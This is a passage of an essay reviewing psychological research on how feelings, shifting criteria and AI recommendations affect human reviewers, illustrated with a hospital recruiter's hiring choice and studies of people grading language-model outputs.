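Finucane and colleagues acknowledged another possible explanation, that people might calmly work out whether a technology does more good than harm and then give that net verdict whether asked about risk or benefit. In the second experiment, just over 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading a short text about each. Each text covered only risk or only benefit, so students could not calculate one from the other. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students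 lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits.

Individual students were less predictable than these averages suggest. The text moved the rating it targeted in the intended direction in only half of the 657 trials. In those trials, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not change in 31%, and moved the opposite way in 23%.

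In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how information about either risk or benefit changed the average rating of the other.

| The text claimed that | Rating the text did not discuss | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
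| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. In the fourth case, people who read that a technology had few benefits lowered their benefit ratings but didn't come to see it as riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that low benefits may not provoke much feeling, or that people have some sense of how risk and benefit are actually related.

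The effect is therefore fairly solid, but its cause is less certain. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither the original experiment nor the replication showed that a change in feeling produced the change in ratings. People may understand "risky" to mean "bad". Some may also have reasonably inferred benefits from information about safety. The text on nuclear safety mentioned that federal regulators work at every plant, and a reader might conclude that the government considers the industry useful.

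Whatever the mechanism, this result suggests that having reviewers score each criterion separately may not keep their feelings out of the scores. Participants rated risk and benefit on separate scales, yet information about one still changed their ratings of the other. Finucane and colleagues compare this to the *halo effect*, in which a good overall impression raises the ratings of specific qualities. If the recruiter's pleasure in B's letter raises her scores for B's payroll experience and work test, she can apply her stated weights perfectly and still choose the applicant she liked. This can happen even if she never redefines payroll experience to suit B. Only scores from someone who had not read the letter would reveal the problem.

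### Cake, fruit salad and a seven-digit number

Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999), in *Heart and Mind in Conflict*, used a real choice and, unlike Finucane and colleagues, asked people about their feelings. They had 165 students memorise a number in one room and recall it in another. Some students had a two-digit number and others a seven-digit number, which takes up working memory. A cart between the rooms held two snacks, chocolate cake and fruit salad, and each student took a ticket for one. Some students saw only photographs of the snacks.

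With real food on the cart, 63% of the students memorizing seven digits chose cake, compared with 41% of those memorizing two. Among students who saw only photographs, 42% of those memorizing seven digits chose cake.

Afterwards, the students rated how strongly each snack had tempted them and how healthy and wise a choice it was. On a seven-point scale for health and wisdom, students who saw the real food gave the cake an average of 3.06 with seven digits to remember and 3.24 with two. Both groups gave the fruit salad about 6 and found the cake about equally tempting. So the students with seven digits to remember still knew that the fruit was the sensible option, but that knowledge seems to have had less influence on what they took. A reviewer in the same state could know her criteria, score the files correctly if asked, and still base her decisions on something else.

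The experiment is limited evidence about reviewers. No student had promised to choose by health, so those who chose cake did not violate a criterion they had stated. The students gave their ratings after choosing, when they may have been justifying their choice. The differences were only just statistically significant. Some later experiments found that memory load made people more impatient or led them to eat more, while others found no effect.

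The photographs also raise the question of whether a video of an applicant draws reviewers away from their criteria more than a transcript of the same interview does. It may, if vividness gives feelings more influence when people are mentally busy. This is a guess from a study of snacks, but an institution could test it cheaply.

### Moods that have nothing to do with the case

The temptation in the cake study was *integral* affect, a feeling caused by the thing being judged. Researchers distinguish it from *incidental* affect, such as a bad mood that a reviewer brings to work. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed in *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being* (1983) that people use moods as information. They ask themselves how they feel about something, and mistake a mood they were already in for a reaction to it.

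In the best-known test, interviewers telephoned students on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Students said they were more satisfied on sunny days, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather. Schwarz and Clore proposed that this question reminded students why they felt gloomy, so they stopped treating the gloom as evidence about their lives. If this is right, a reviewer can discount a mood once she knows where it came from. Discounting her delight in a covering letter would be harder, because the letter is part of the application.

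The weather study had fewer than 100 participants, and larger studies have mostly failed to support it. *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (Lucas and Lawless, 2013) compared weather records with the answers of more than a million Americans and found no reliable effect on life satisfaction. *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being* (Yap, Wortman and colleagues, 2017) reported nine direct and conceptual replications of this line of research, each with 118 to 401 people. Most found no significant effect, and the significant effects were much smaller than those reported earlier.

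Evidence on mood and the affect heuristic is also unclear. An earlier study found that a negative mood strengthened the link between risk and benefit ratings. In Efendic and colleagues' American sample, the link was stronger among people in a more pleasant mood, but few participants felt bad enough for a proper comparison. Life satisfaction is also a very broad question, and mood might matter more or less when someone is judging a file full of facts. This evidence wouldn't justify spending much on reviewers' moods, and there is better support for concern about their feelings toward the case itself.

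### When reasons do worse than feelings

People do not necessarily follow sensible criteria when they set their feelings aside. *Lay Rationalism and Inconsistency Between Predicted Experience and Decision* (2003), by Christopher Hsee and colleagues, describes how people often choose what they can justify over what they expect to enjoy. In an earlier study by Hsee, participants imagined choosing between a small chocolate shaped like a heart and a larger, more expensive one shaped like a cockroach. Most chose the cockroach, although most expected to enjoy the heart more.

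*Lay rationalism* is a preference for options that look better on economic value, hard numbers or main function. A reviewer who must defend her decisions has good reason to share this preference, and an AI system's score gives her a hard number to cite. She could like applicant B, know that her criteria favour B too, and still choose A because A scored 83 and B scored 79. Telling her to ignore her feelings would not help, since they favoured the same applicant as her criteria. But Hsee's participants were choosing things for themselves, so applying this to official decisions is speculative.

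Reasoning can also make judgements worse. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, in *Thinking Too Much* (1991), had 49 students taste five brands of strawberry jam that experts had already ranked. Among students who only rated the jams, the ratings came fairly close to the experts', with an average correlation of 0.55. Among those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was only 0.11. Wilson and Schooler concluded that the second group had focused on features that were easy to put into words, whether or not those features made a jam good.

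Students who disagree with experts about jam may not be wrong. The study is also a poor argument against stated criteria in general, because the students made up their reasons on the spot. A hospital could choose its criteria by checking which qualities its best payroll staff share and its worst lack. But many institutions choose them much as the students did, by asking someone to write down what seems important. If the qualities that are easy to write down aren't the ones that matter, a reviewer's intuition may be better than her criteria, and following them more strictly will produce worse decisions.

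Whether a reviewer's intuition deserves trust depends mainly on how she acquired it. Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the skill of fire commanders, tried to settle their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that an intuition deserves trust only if the environment contains stable signs of what will happen and the person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. They also agreed that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

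An experienced nurse on a ward for premature babies may meet both conditions. Infections produce signs, and she soon learns which babies were ill. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could recognise infections before the blood tests came back. If such a nurse overrides an AI system because a baby "looks wrong", her feeling may contain information that isn't in any written criterion. The hospital's recruiter is in a much worse position because she hears about her hires only months later, if at all, and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Kahneman and Klein cite an older survey of expertise in which personnel selectors were among the professionals who performed poorly.

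The affect heuristic's proponents think feelings can also improve decisions. Finucane and colleagues draw on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who argued that past outcomes leave good or bad feelings attached to mental images, and that these feelings make later decisions quicker and more accurate. People with certain kinds of brain damage lack these feelings and make worse decisions. A reviewer's feelings about an applicant can thus reflect her experience or the fact that the applicant reminds her of her friends, and she may not be able to tell which by introspection.

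### Are there really two types of thinking?

In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh argue that dividing mental processes into two types is a mistake. The division assumes that certain features always occur together, so that a fast process should also be unconscious, unintentional and hard to control. These features often occur separately. A practised driver uses little attention on a familiar road, but she is driving on purpose and can stop when she likes. They also say that the two-type scheme has little evidence behind it and encourages people to think of fast judgement as irrational.

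Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues replied the same year in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*. They accept that the features do not come in fixed packages, but say that current theories don't require them to. Evans and Stanovich define the two types of process by whether they run by themselves or need working memory, and the other features can vary. This answers the objection, but it also means that people can't use the theory to infer that a quick decision was emotional or a slow one careful, as many outside psychology do.

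Wim De Neys, a dual-process theorist himself, has raised a more specific problem. In *Fast Logic?* (2017), he and Bence Bago asked people to answer reasoning problems twice, first with a very short deadline and something else to remember, then with as much time as they wanted. Most people who were right at the end had been right at the start, whereas on the usual dual-process account they should often have begun with the wrong answer and then corrected it.

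De Neys developed this into a different model in *Advancing Theorizing About Fast-and-Slow Thinking* (2023). In this model, people can have several intuitions about the same problem, including logically correct ones, and they start to deliberate when two similarly strong intuitions point to different answers. If one is much stronger, they feel no conflict and don't deliberate. For a recruiter, this would mean that stated criteria can become intuitive with practice. It would also mean that she is least likely to stop and think when a charming letter conflicts with a criterion she was given last week, because the new criterion is not yet intuitive enough to make her doubt her response to the letter.

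Bago and De Neys used problems that have a correct answer and that most educated people have practised since school, so their finding may not extend to a freshly written list of hiring criteria. Most of the evidence in this area doesn't depend on who is right. For example, Shiv and Fedorikhin's students chose cake more often under a memory load, and that result holds whether the load blocked a second type of thinking or left less capacity for the only type there is. The dispute matters more for remedies. If applying criteria always requires slow thinking, institutions must find ways to slow reviewers down. But if it can become a habit, practice with feedback on clear conflict cases might work as well and take much less time.

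### Feelings in the review of AI advice

Almost none of this research involved AI. One link comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. In the most famous problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who score low on the test are more inclined to go with their first answer.

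In 11 online studies with over 2,400 participants, described in a research abstract from Harvard, people who relied on intuition preferred to get more of their advice from humans than from algorithms, partly because they believed human advisers were more accurate. Intuitive reviewers might therefore be quicker to disregard an AI system, so fast thinking may not always lead to automation bias. But the studies examined whose advice people wanted, not how they used it, and reviewers usually get the AI's recommendation whether they want it or not. The test used to identify intuitive thinkers also measures numerical ability to some extent, so people who score as less intuitive may simply be more comfortable with algorithms.

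In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply dual-process theory to people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps and ask for permission along the way. They argue that oversight requires slow, deliberate thinking, but that the work consists largely of routine approvals, which encourage fast thinking, and that people don't easily switch between the two mid-task. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. They also cite research in which people treated fluent writing or citations as a sign that an AI's answer was accurate. This is a clear case of attribute substitution, since fluency is much easier to judge than accuracy.

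Their paper argues for a position and does not measure feelings. Approval fatigue sounds more like a lack of feeling than an excess of it. Fluency is a more likely example of the affect heuristic, because people may enjoy reading a well-written answer, just as raters may like one that flatters them. But people could also be using fluency as a rule of thumb, without feeling any pleasure.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) measured emotion around AI advice in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. A second group first heard six other people answer by video call, all following a script. The other two groups heard recordings, played by a hidden assistant, that they believed came from an AI system. One of these groups heard only the system's answers, while the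 other also heard a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what most people consider right.

Venerina and colleagues report that the AI with reasoning influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and more than the AI without reasoning. In the group with the human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed markedly from what participants wrote privately, compared with under 3% with either version of the AI. They take this to mean that people agreed with other humans only in public but were persuaded by the AI's reasons.

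Participants also rated their emotions on a standard questionnaire before and after the session. Positive feelings fell slightly and negative feelings rose slightly. These changes did not differ significantly between groups, including the control group, which had received no advice. The most likely explanation is that deciding who should die is unpleasant. Reactions varied more in the interviews, where some people described anxiety at disagreeing with the human group and others dismissed the AI as a "soulless machine". But Venerina and colleagues use these interviews as illustrations and did not analyse them systematically.

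The emotional measurements therefore show very little about how feelings affected decisions. A person could have felt alarm at one dilemma, relief when the AI offered a way out, and irritation at the next, and the questionnaire at the end would have missed all of it. The article also describes the measure of conformity inconsistently, in one place as the share of answers that matched the scripted ones and in another as closeness to the control group's answers. The script was meant to contradict the control group, so someone whose answers were close to the control group's should have conformed less. Until the researchers resolve this inconsistency, the comparison between the AI and the human majority is hard to rely on.

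Nobody in that experiment stated their criteria beforehand. The workshops on checking a language model's grading are a little more relevant, because the reviewers had a sample solution and reported both frustration and enjoyment. But the researchers did not measure how much those feelings led reviewers to depart from the solution. Shiv and Fedorikhin measured feelings and beliefs about health, but health was the researchers' standard, and their study did not involve AI. No published study appears to have measured both a reviewer's feelings about each case and her adherence to criteria she had stated in advance, so the claim that feelings displace stated criteria in AI review is an inference from experiments on other subjects.

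Such a study would not be difficult. A recruiter would state her weights, other people would score the files on each criterion, and researchers would fit an equation to her ratings:

rating = a + b × total implied by the criteria + c × liking

If c is zero, the recruiter's liking for an applicant adds nothing to her rating once the criteria are taken into account. But if b is 0.8 and c is 0.3, her liking can change which of the original two applicants she rates higher. A leads by 0.7 on the criteria, which gives A a 0.56-point advantage in her rating. If she likes B three points more, B gets a 0.9-point advantage from that, so she rates B higher.

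Even if c is positive, she may like B because she noticed something relevant that the criteria omit, so the researchers would need to attach warm and neutral letters to applicants at random. They could also randomize the AI's recommendation, to see whether a "high fit" label makes her like an applicant more or only makes her accept one she doesn't like. If they asked how much she liked the applicants after the decision, she might report liking whomever she had chosen, but asking beforehand might make her wary of her own feelings, as Schwarz and Clore believed a question about the weather did. Having similar recruiters rate how much they like the applicants would avoid both problems, though it would miss whatever is peculiar to her.

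## Why criteria change once the case has been seen

A reviewer's feelings can lead her to ignore her criteria, but she can also keep using the criteria and change what they mean. The hospital recruiter did this when she decided that keeping a family restaurant's books counted as payroll experience. Because the recruiter read the file, thought about the job and can give a reason for her choice, a colleague would think she had been diligent, and might be right.

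### Redefining merit to suit the applicant

The best-known experiments on how people change their criteria are in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen. In the first, students evaluated applicants for police chief. One set of credentials described someone streetwise who had worked in rough neighbourhoods but had little formal education. The other described someone well educated with little street experience. The researchers varied whether each set belonged to a man or a woman.

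Students favoured the man by changing the weights in the additive model. They gave men and women with the same record similar scores for qualities such as toughness and cleverness, but they rated education as more important to the job when the man was the educated applicant than when he was the streetwise one. They did not adjust the weights in this way to favour the woman's credentials.

In the second study, the job was professor of women's studies. The students preferred a woman and redefined the job to suit whatever credentials she had.

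In the third study, the discrimination disappeared among students who committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender. This result matters most for reviewers because it suggests that adjusting the criteria helped produce the discrimination. If students had chosen an applicant first and adjusted the criteria only to justify that choice, committing early would have removed the justification without changing the choice. But rating the criteria first may instead have made students think harder, or led them to expect that someone would check their consistency.

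Tierney, Hardy and colleagues revisited this work with a much larger sample in *Creative destruction in science* (2020). They combined materials from the police chief study with materials from a 2007 study by Uhlmann and Cohen on people who feel objective. Uhlmann also worked on the replication, so it was only partly independent.

| | Original studies | Tierney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred applicant for a typically male job | The man, especially among male evaluators | The woman among male evaluators, neither consistently among female evaluators |
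| Whose credentials the criteria favoured | The man's | Nobody's overall, but the woman's among people who thought themselves highly objective |
| Effect of making men feel objective | More discrimination against women | More favourable ratings of women |
| Effect of committing to criteria first | Discrimination disappeared | Not tested |

The men favored women slightly, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. But 184 of the 194 scientists who forecast the results had expected male evaluators to discriminate against women.

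The original findings may have been flukes, since the samples were small. Attitudes may also have changed in the 15 years between the studies. Tierney and colleagues found most support for a third explanation, that participants now recognise what such experiments are testing and try not to look sexist. People who had taken part in a similar study before were more likely to favour women. If this explanation is right, the replication is weak evidence of how a recruiter would judge forty files alone, without an experimenter watching.

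Hiring experiments therefore give only weak support to the general claim that people change their criteria to suit the applicant they favour. In the replication, the pattern appeared only among people who rated themselves as highly objective, and it ran in the opposite direction to Uhlmann and Cohen's prediction. Because it was confined to one subgroup, this result needs its own replication before anyone relies on it.

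### Committing to a standard before the result

Better evidence about commitment comes from a different kind of judgement. In a 2019 study by Charles Ebersole, which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed, parents and people who planned to have children read about studies comparing day care with care at home. One had assigned children to day care or home care at random, and another had used statistics to match similar children. Before learning the results, some participants said which method they considered more valid.

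Participants who hadn't committed themselves tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs about child care. Those who had committed themselves showed no such tendency. The sample was large and Ebersole had registered his predictions in advance, so this is stronger evidence than the police chief study. However, it concerns the choice between two research methods, and someone reviewing a hiring file can adjust her standards in many more places.

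The reanalysis also tested whether people adjust their standards to fit what they want or what they already believe. Some participants believed that home care was better for children but expected to use day care themselves. An earlier study by Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross had found that such people favoured whichever method gave the result they hoped for, but in Ebersole's much larger sample, they favoured the method that supported their beliefs. A recruiter may therefore adjust her definition of experience because she expects B to be good, even if she has no wish for B to get the job.

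Such an adjustment can be rational, because people often have good reason to judge a standard by the results it produces. If the three best payroll administrators in a hospital fail a new payroll test, it is sensible to conclude that the test is flawed. But the recruiter has known B for only ten minutes, so her belief in B is too weak to count as evidence against her own definition.

Vague criteria are easier to reinterpret. Uhlmann and Nosek (2012) describe earlier research in which people tended to rate themselves far above average on qualities such as athletic ability, but less so when someone else had defined the quality beforehand. In another study they cite, people who had just received bad feedback on a test were more likely to define excellence in terms of traits they had. "Payroll experience" is just as easy to reinterpret until the recruiter defines what counts.

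### Feeling objective and promising to be fair

Institutions commonly ask reviewers to be objective, but this can do harm. Uhlmann and Cohen found in *I think it, therefore it's true* (2007) that prompting people to think of themselves as objective increased gender discrimination in their hiring decisions, particularly among those who endorsed stereotypes or had just been led to think of them. They suggested that people who feel objective treat their own beliefs as valid, and so as fit to act on.

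Later studies have not supported this finding. *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* repeated one of the experiments with male university students in Japan and found no significant effects. That result alone is weak evidence, because stereotypes and hiring customs differ between the two countries, but Tierney and colleagues then found the reverse effect among men. The 2007 paper is therefore not a good reason for institutions to stop asking for objectivity, though they also have little reason to think that asking for it works.

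In *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*, Castilla and Benard (2010) studied what happens when an organisation states its criterion openly. Across three experiments, 445 people with managerial experience read profiles of employees and recommended bonuses, promotions and dismissals. When the company's core values stressed merit, participants gave a man a larger bonus than a woman who had performed equally well. They did not show this preference when the company's values did not stress merit.

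If merit is the criterion, equal performance should earn equal bonuses, so these managers followed the criterion less well when the company announced it. Castilla and Benard suggest that working for a meritocratic company may make managers feel that they are already fair and therefore less inclined to watch themselves. That explanation relies partly on the 2007 objectivity finding, which now looks doubtful. The result recurred in all three experiments, though the same researchers ran them all. The experiments also tested a general value, merit, rather than a specific list of weighted criteria that managers could use to calculate bonuses.

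A study of age discrimination shows that reviewers' stated criteria can improve while their decisions stay the same. In *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity* (2014), Lindner, Graser and Nosek found that people exposed to norms calling for fair treatment rated expertise as more important to their decision and the applicant's age as less important. But among people who thought of themselves as objective, the norms did not change their preference for the younger applicant. An institution that surveyed these people about their criteria would wrongly conclude that its fairness policy had worked.

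### Evidence that leans towards the leader

Research on ordinary choices offers two explanations for how someone could change a criterion without meaning to, and neither requires prejudice or even a strong preference.

*The Distortion of Information During Decisions* (Russo, Medvec and Meloy, 1996) describes one reason criteria change. Once people lean towards an option, they read new information as more favourable to it than it is. To measure this, researchers usually ask people to compare two options, such as two restaurants, one fact at a time. After each fact, people say how strongly it favours either option and which option is now ahead. Other people provide a baseline by rating the same facts without choosing between the options. The distortion is how much more the first group's ratings favour the leading option than the baseline ratings do.

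Small distortions can decide a close case. Suppose the recruiter reads four facts about applicants A and B. An impartial reader would score them +1, −1, −1 and 0, where a positive score favours B. The total is −1, so A should win. But if the recruiter shifts each score by 0.6 towards whoever is ahead when she reads it, the scores become +1, −0.4, −0.4 and +0.6, and B wins by 0.8.

| Fact | Impartial score | Recruiter's score | Running total |
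|---|---|---|---|
| Covering letter | +1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Employment history | −1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Reference | −1 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Work test | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |

B wins because B's letter put B ahead. After that, the recruiter gave the evidence against B less than half its value, and counted a work test that favoured neither applicant as evidence for B. If she had read the same facts in the opposite order, A would have gone ahead when she read the reference and won by 2.2. The size of the shift is invented, but the example shows why reading order can matter even to someone who starts with no favourite. A "high fit" label at the top of a file could have the same effect as the letter, by putting one applicant ahead before she reads anything else.

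The recruiter's weights haven't changed, so her score sheet would not reveal the problem.

### Weights that shift to fit the choice

Dan Simon, Keith Holyoak and their colleagues found that the importance people give to criteria can change too. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999), Holyoak and Simon gave people an invented lawsuit in which a software company, Quest, had sued an investor, Smith, for posting a damaging message about it on an electronic bulletin board. One disputed question was whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper, which is responsible for what it publishes, or a telephone network, which only carries what people say.

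Participants first gave their views on such questions separately, before they knew about the lawsuit, and each person's answers weren't especially consistent with one another. After they had considered the case, their answers supported their verdict. People who sided with Quest now thought the bulletin board was more like a newspaper than they had before, and their opinions on the other disputed points had also moved in Quest's favour. Holyoak and Simon call these changes *coherence shifts*.

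Their explanation is that people reason from conclusions back to criteria as well as from criteria to conclusions. In this account, criteria, evidence and conclusions form a network in which each item strengthens those that agree with it and weakens those that don't. A slight lean towards Quest makes the newspaper comparison look better, which strengthens the lean, and this continues until the network stabilises. The decision then feels easy because the considerations against it seem much weaker. The shifts begin before people commit to a verdict, so they aren't only excuses made up afterwards.

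*Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, 2004) reports the same effect with job offers. Participants rated features such as salary and commuting time, then considered two offers that each had some of the better features. As they came to prefer one offer, they valued its strong points more and the other offer's strong points less. When the researchers placed one job in an attractive part of town to make participants favor it, their opinions of its unrelated features also improved.

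Small shifts in weight can be enough to change a decision. The hospital recruiter's original weights put A ahead by 6.9 to 6.2. If eight percentage points move from payroll experience to clear writing, the weights become 42% for experience, 30% for the work test and 28% for writing, and the totals are:

- A: 0.42 × 8 + 0.30 × 7 + 0.28 × 4 = 6.58
- B: 0.42 × 4 + 0.30 × 8 + 0.28 × 9 = 6.60

B is now just ahead. The recruiter could truthfully say that experience still mattered most to her and writing least. She would probably not notice any change without the original figures in front of her.

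Coherence shifts show that a reviewer's description of her criteria after a decision is poor evidence of the criteria she started with. A recruiter who sincerely reports that she "always thought writing was important" may believe this as a result of the choice she made. The shifts don't prove that anyone decided badly, since both verdicts in the Quest case were defensible. These experiments also used invented cases, and participants had no duty to keep their first ratings.

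### Criteria that people discover by judging

People who evaluate language models have found that criteria fixed in advance are often not good enough to use, so changing them is not always a fault.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool for developers who want to check a model's outputs automatically. The developer chooses criteria, which GPT-4 can suggest, and marks a sample of outputs good or bad. Meanwhile, GPT-4 writes several possible checks for each criterion, and EvalGen keeps those that best match the developer's marks.

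Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes, thinking aloud as they worked, in sessions of 45 to 75 minutes. The standard task used a set of 100 tweets. A model had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities in each tweet, describe each entity in a sentence, and avoid treating hashtags as entities. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and the other seven chose criteria first.

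Shankar and colleagues found that participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but also needed to grade outputs to work out their criteria. They called the resulting changes criteria drift and saw two kinds, each in five of the nine participants. In the first, participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a type of bad output they hadn't expected. In the second, they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

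The rule against hashtags caused another problem. If a tweet contained #Nike, the model sometimes listed "Nike" without the symbol. One participant thought this broke the rule, and another thought it was exactly what the model should do. A third hadn't considered the question until it came up, and said "it's hard to know until you see it." The rule as written didn't cover this case, so nobody was bending it to help a favourite.

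Several participants went back to change earlier grades. But one twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with previous marks, despite believing it was fine. Anyone measuring this person's adherence by consistency would have counted those two grades as successes.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to determine criteria completely before people judge outputs. Nine participants are too few to show that this is impossible. Most of them also started from GPT-4's suggestions rather than from criteria they had thought through themselves, so some of the changes in their criteria may have come from finding out that they disagreed with GPT-4. Participants gave each output a single mark for all criteria together, and three found it hard to keep every criterion in mind. A participant who changed a grade may therefore have been correcting a mistake in applying the old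 criteria.

The sessions were short, but Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants' criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw, and a new model or a reworded instruction would produce different outputs. They compare this to grading, where teachers often revise a marking scheme as common errors appear and then regrade the earlier papers.

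In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024), Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues later compared the criteria people set before and after seeing a model's outputs. They recommend involving experts early and using lay users and language models to complement them at other stages. A before-and-after comparison can show how criteria change, but it can't show by itself whether they improved.

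The participants who relaxed the proper noun rule, for example, may have realised that one stray common noun does no harm to the people who will use the output. Or they may have seen that the model often broke the rule and lowered their standard until its output passed. It is hard to tell which happened, because the new rule would be the same in either case and participants would probably give the same explanation for it.

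### Telling learning from rationalising

A reviewer's own explanation can't settle whether her change of criterion is honest or a rationalisation, so an institution has to look at how she uses the new criterion. If she has learned something about the job, the lesson should be acceptable to someone with no stake in the present case, and it should apply to other cases too. This suggests three tests, each of which can wrongly pass a rationalisation or reject an honest change.

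To test whether someone would adopt the criterion without knowing whom it favours, the hospital could give a second recruiter the job description and two definitions of payroll experience, one that includes keeping a small firm's books and one that doesn't. She would choose between them without seeing any files. Uhlmann and Cohen's third study used a similar approach: the students who committed to criteria did so before learning the applicant's gender. Asking the first recruiter to imagine that A had kept the restaurant's books is easier but a much weaker test, because coherence shifts may already have changed what seems reasonable to her.

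The test is weakest when a criterion can reasonably be defined in more than one way, which is also when it is easiest to bend. Both definitions of payroll experience are defensible, just as education and street experience are both plausible requirements for a police chief. If a blind colleague approves the wider definition, that shows a reasonable person could hold it, but the first recruiter may still have picked it to favour B. It may be impossible to tell from a single case. Uhlmann and Cohen could detect bending only by comparing groups of people who had seen different applicants. A hospital would similarly need a series of decisions in which the wider definition sometimes helped the recruiter's favourite and sometimes hurt them.

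A blind colleague can also reject a real discovery. She hasn't seen the tweet about Nike, so she may not understand why the hashtag rule needs an exception. The remedy is to show her only the facts that prompted the change. For the recruiter's new definition, she would see a description of the bookkeeping work but not B's name, letter or label. A colleague who shares the recruiter's prejudices may still approve a rule that harms the same people, such as one against gaps in employment.

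**Does the reviewer apply the criterion to earlier cases?** The wider definition of payroll experience put B ahead with a total of 7.2. But suppose A kept a sports club's accounts for years, and nobody had counted that work. Under the wider definition, A's experience score rises from 8 to 9 and A's total to 7.4, which puts A ahead again. A recruiter who only wanted a way to invite B has a reason not to reopen A's file.

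She can pass this test with a rule so narrow that it affects nobody else. A rule about "bookkeeping in a family restaurant" changes no earlier score, so she can apply it to all forty files without any risk to B. An auditor should therefore ask how many earlier scores the rule changed, and be more suspicious if it changed only one. Someone else should do the rescoring, because hers is unreliable: she may read A's sports club as a hobby for the same reason she read B's restaurant as a job.

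Reviewers can also be consistent in the wrong way, by making new cases fit old ones. The EvalGen participant who gave two bad marks for the sake of consistency did this. A reviewer who always did so would have a consistent record but would learn nothing from new cases. Even honest reviewers may be unable to apply a changed criterion to earlier cases. For example, if the hospital has already rejected thirty people, reopening their files may be impossible, or unfair to the people it has since invited.

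It also helps to keep a log of every change to the criteria and note which applicant it helped. If the changes had no connection with the current favourite, each would be about equally likely to help or hurt that applicant, and the probability that eight in a row would all help is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. Even a lopsided log doesn't prove bias, because people usually read a favourite's file more closely and so will notice more unlisted strengths there, some of which will be real.

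To test whether the new definition holds on fresh cases, the recruiter writes it down before the next batch of files arrives, and someone checks whether she uses it when it favours applicants she doesn't care for. This should catch shifts that served only one decision. In a later study of job choices, Simon and colleagues found that coherence shifts were temporary and people's ratings moved back towards their original values.

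This test needs enough relevant cases. If one applicant in twenty has kept books for a small firm, a batch of 40 files will contain two such applicants on average, but about one batch in eight will contain none (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). Two relevant files are hardly enough to establish a pattern, so a small hospital might wait a year for an answer. Constructed files would be quicker, but a recruiter who knows she is being tested may be more careful than usual.

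A lasting bias will also pass the test on fresh cases. If the recruiter always warms to people from family businesses, she will apply her new definition faithfully to every one of them, and it will look principled. A sound criterion can also fail because circumstances have changed. A rule about hashtags that suited one model's outputs may be useless for the next model's, and a reviewer who dropped it then would have learned something again.

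The EvalGen study was not designed to run these tests, so it leaves open how much of the drift would have persisted with a new set of tweets, or in a blind choice between "all proper nouns" and "most". Participants could revise grades, but the tool made them finish a round before they could add a criterion. They ran their automated checks on all 100 outputs, including ones they hadn't graded, but most participants looked only for good outputs that a check had wrongly failed, which is a reasonable way to debug a check.

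A criterion can fail all of these tests and still be good. Even if the recruiter widened her definition only because she liked B, people who have kept a restaurant's books may run a payroll very well.

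## How an AI recommendation shifts a reviewer's judgement

The hospital recruiter widened her definition of payroll experience because of something in B's file. The tool's label, "high fit", can also sway her, and it can do so in more than one way. Suppose that she invites anyone whose weighted total reaches 6.5. B's total is 6.2, so B should miss out. After seeing the label, she may still invite B because

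- her overall rating of B moves towards the label, from 6.2 to 6.6 (*anchoring*);
- she still rates B at 6.2, but decides that 6 is enough for someone the tool favours (a lower acceptance threshold);
- she assumes that the tool rewards good writing, so she moves eight percentage points of weight from experience to writing, and B's total rises to 6.6 (a change in weights).

B gets the interview in each case, so the decision alone doesn't show what the label did to her judgement.

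### When following the AI keeps to the criteria

A reviewer can follow a recommendation and still keep to her criteria, because the recommendation may be good evidence of whether a case meets them. Suppose a recruiter correctly judges whether an applicant meets her criteria 75% of the time, the tool is correct 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 30% of applicants. The tool will be right on 22.5% of all applicants and the recruiter on 7.5%. So when they disagree, the tool is right three times out of four, and she would best keep to her own criteria by accepting its recommendation.

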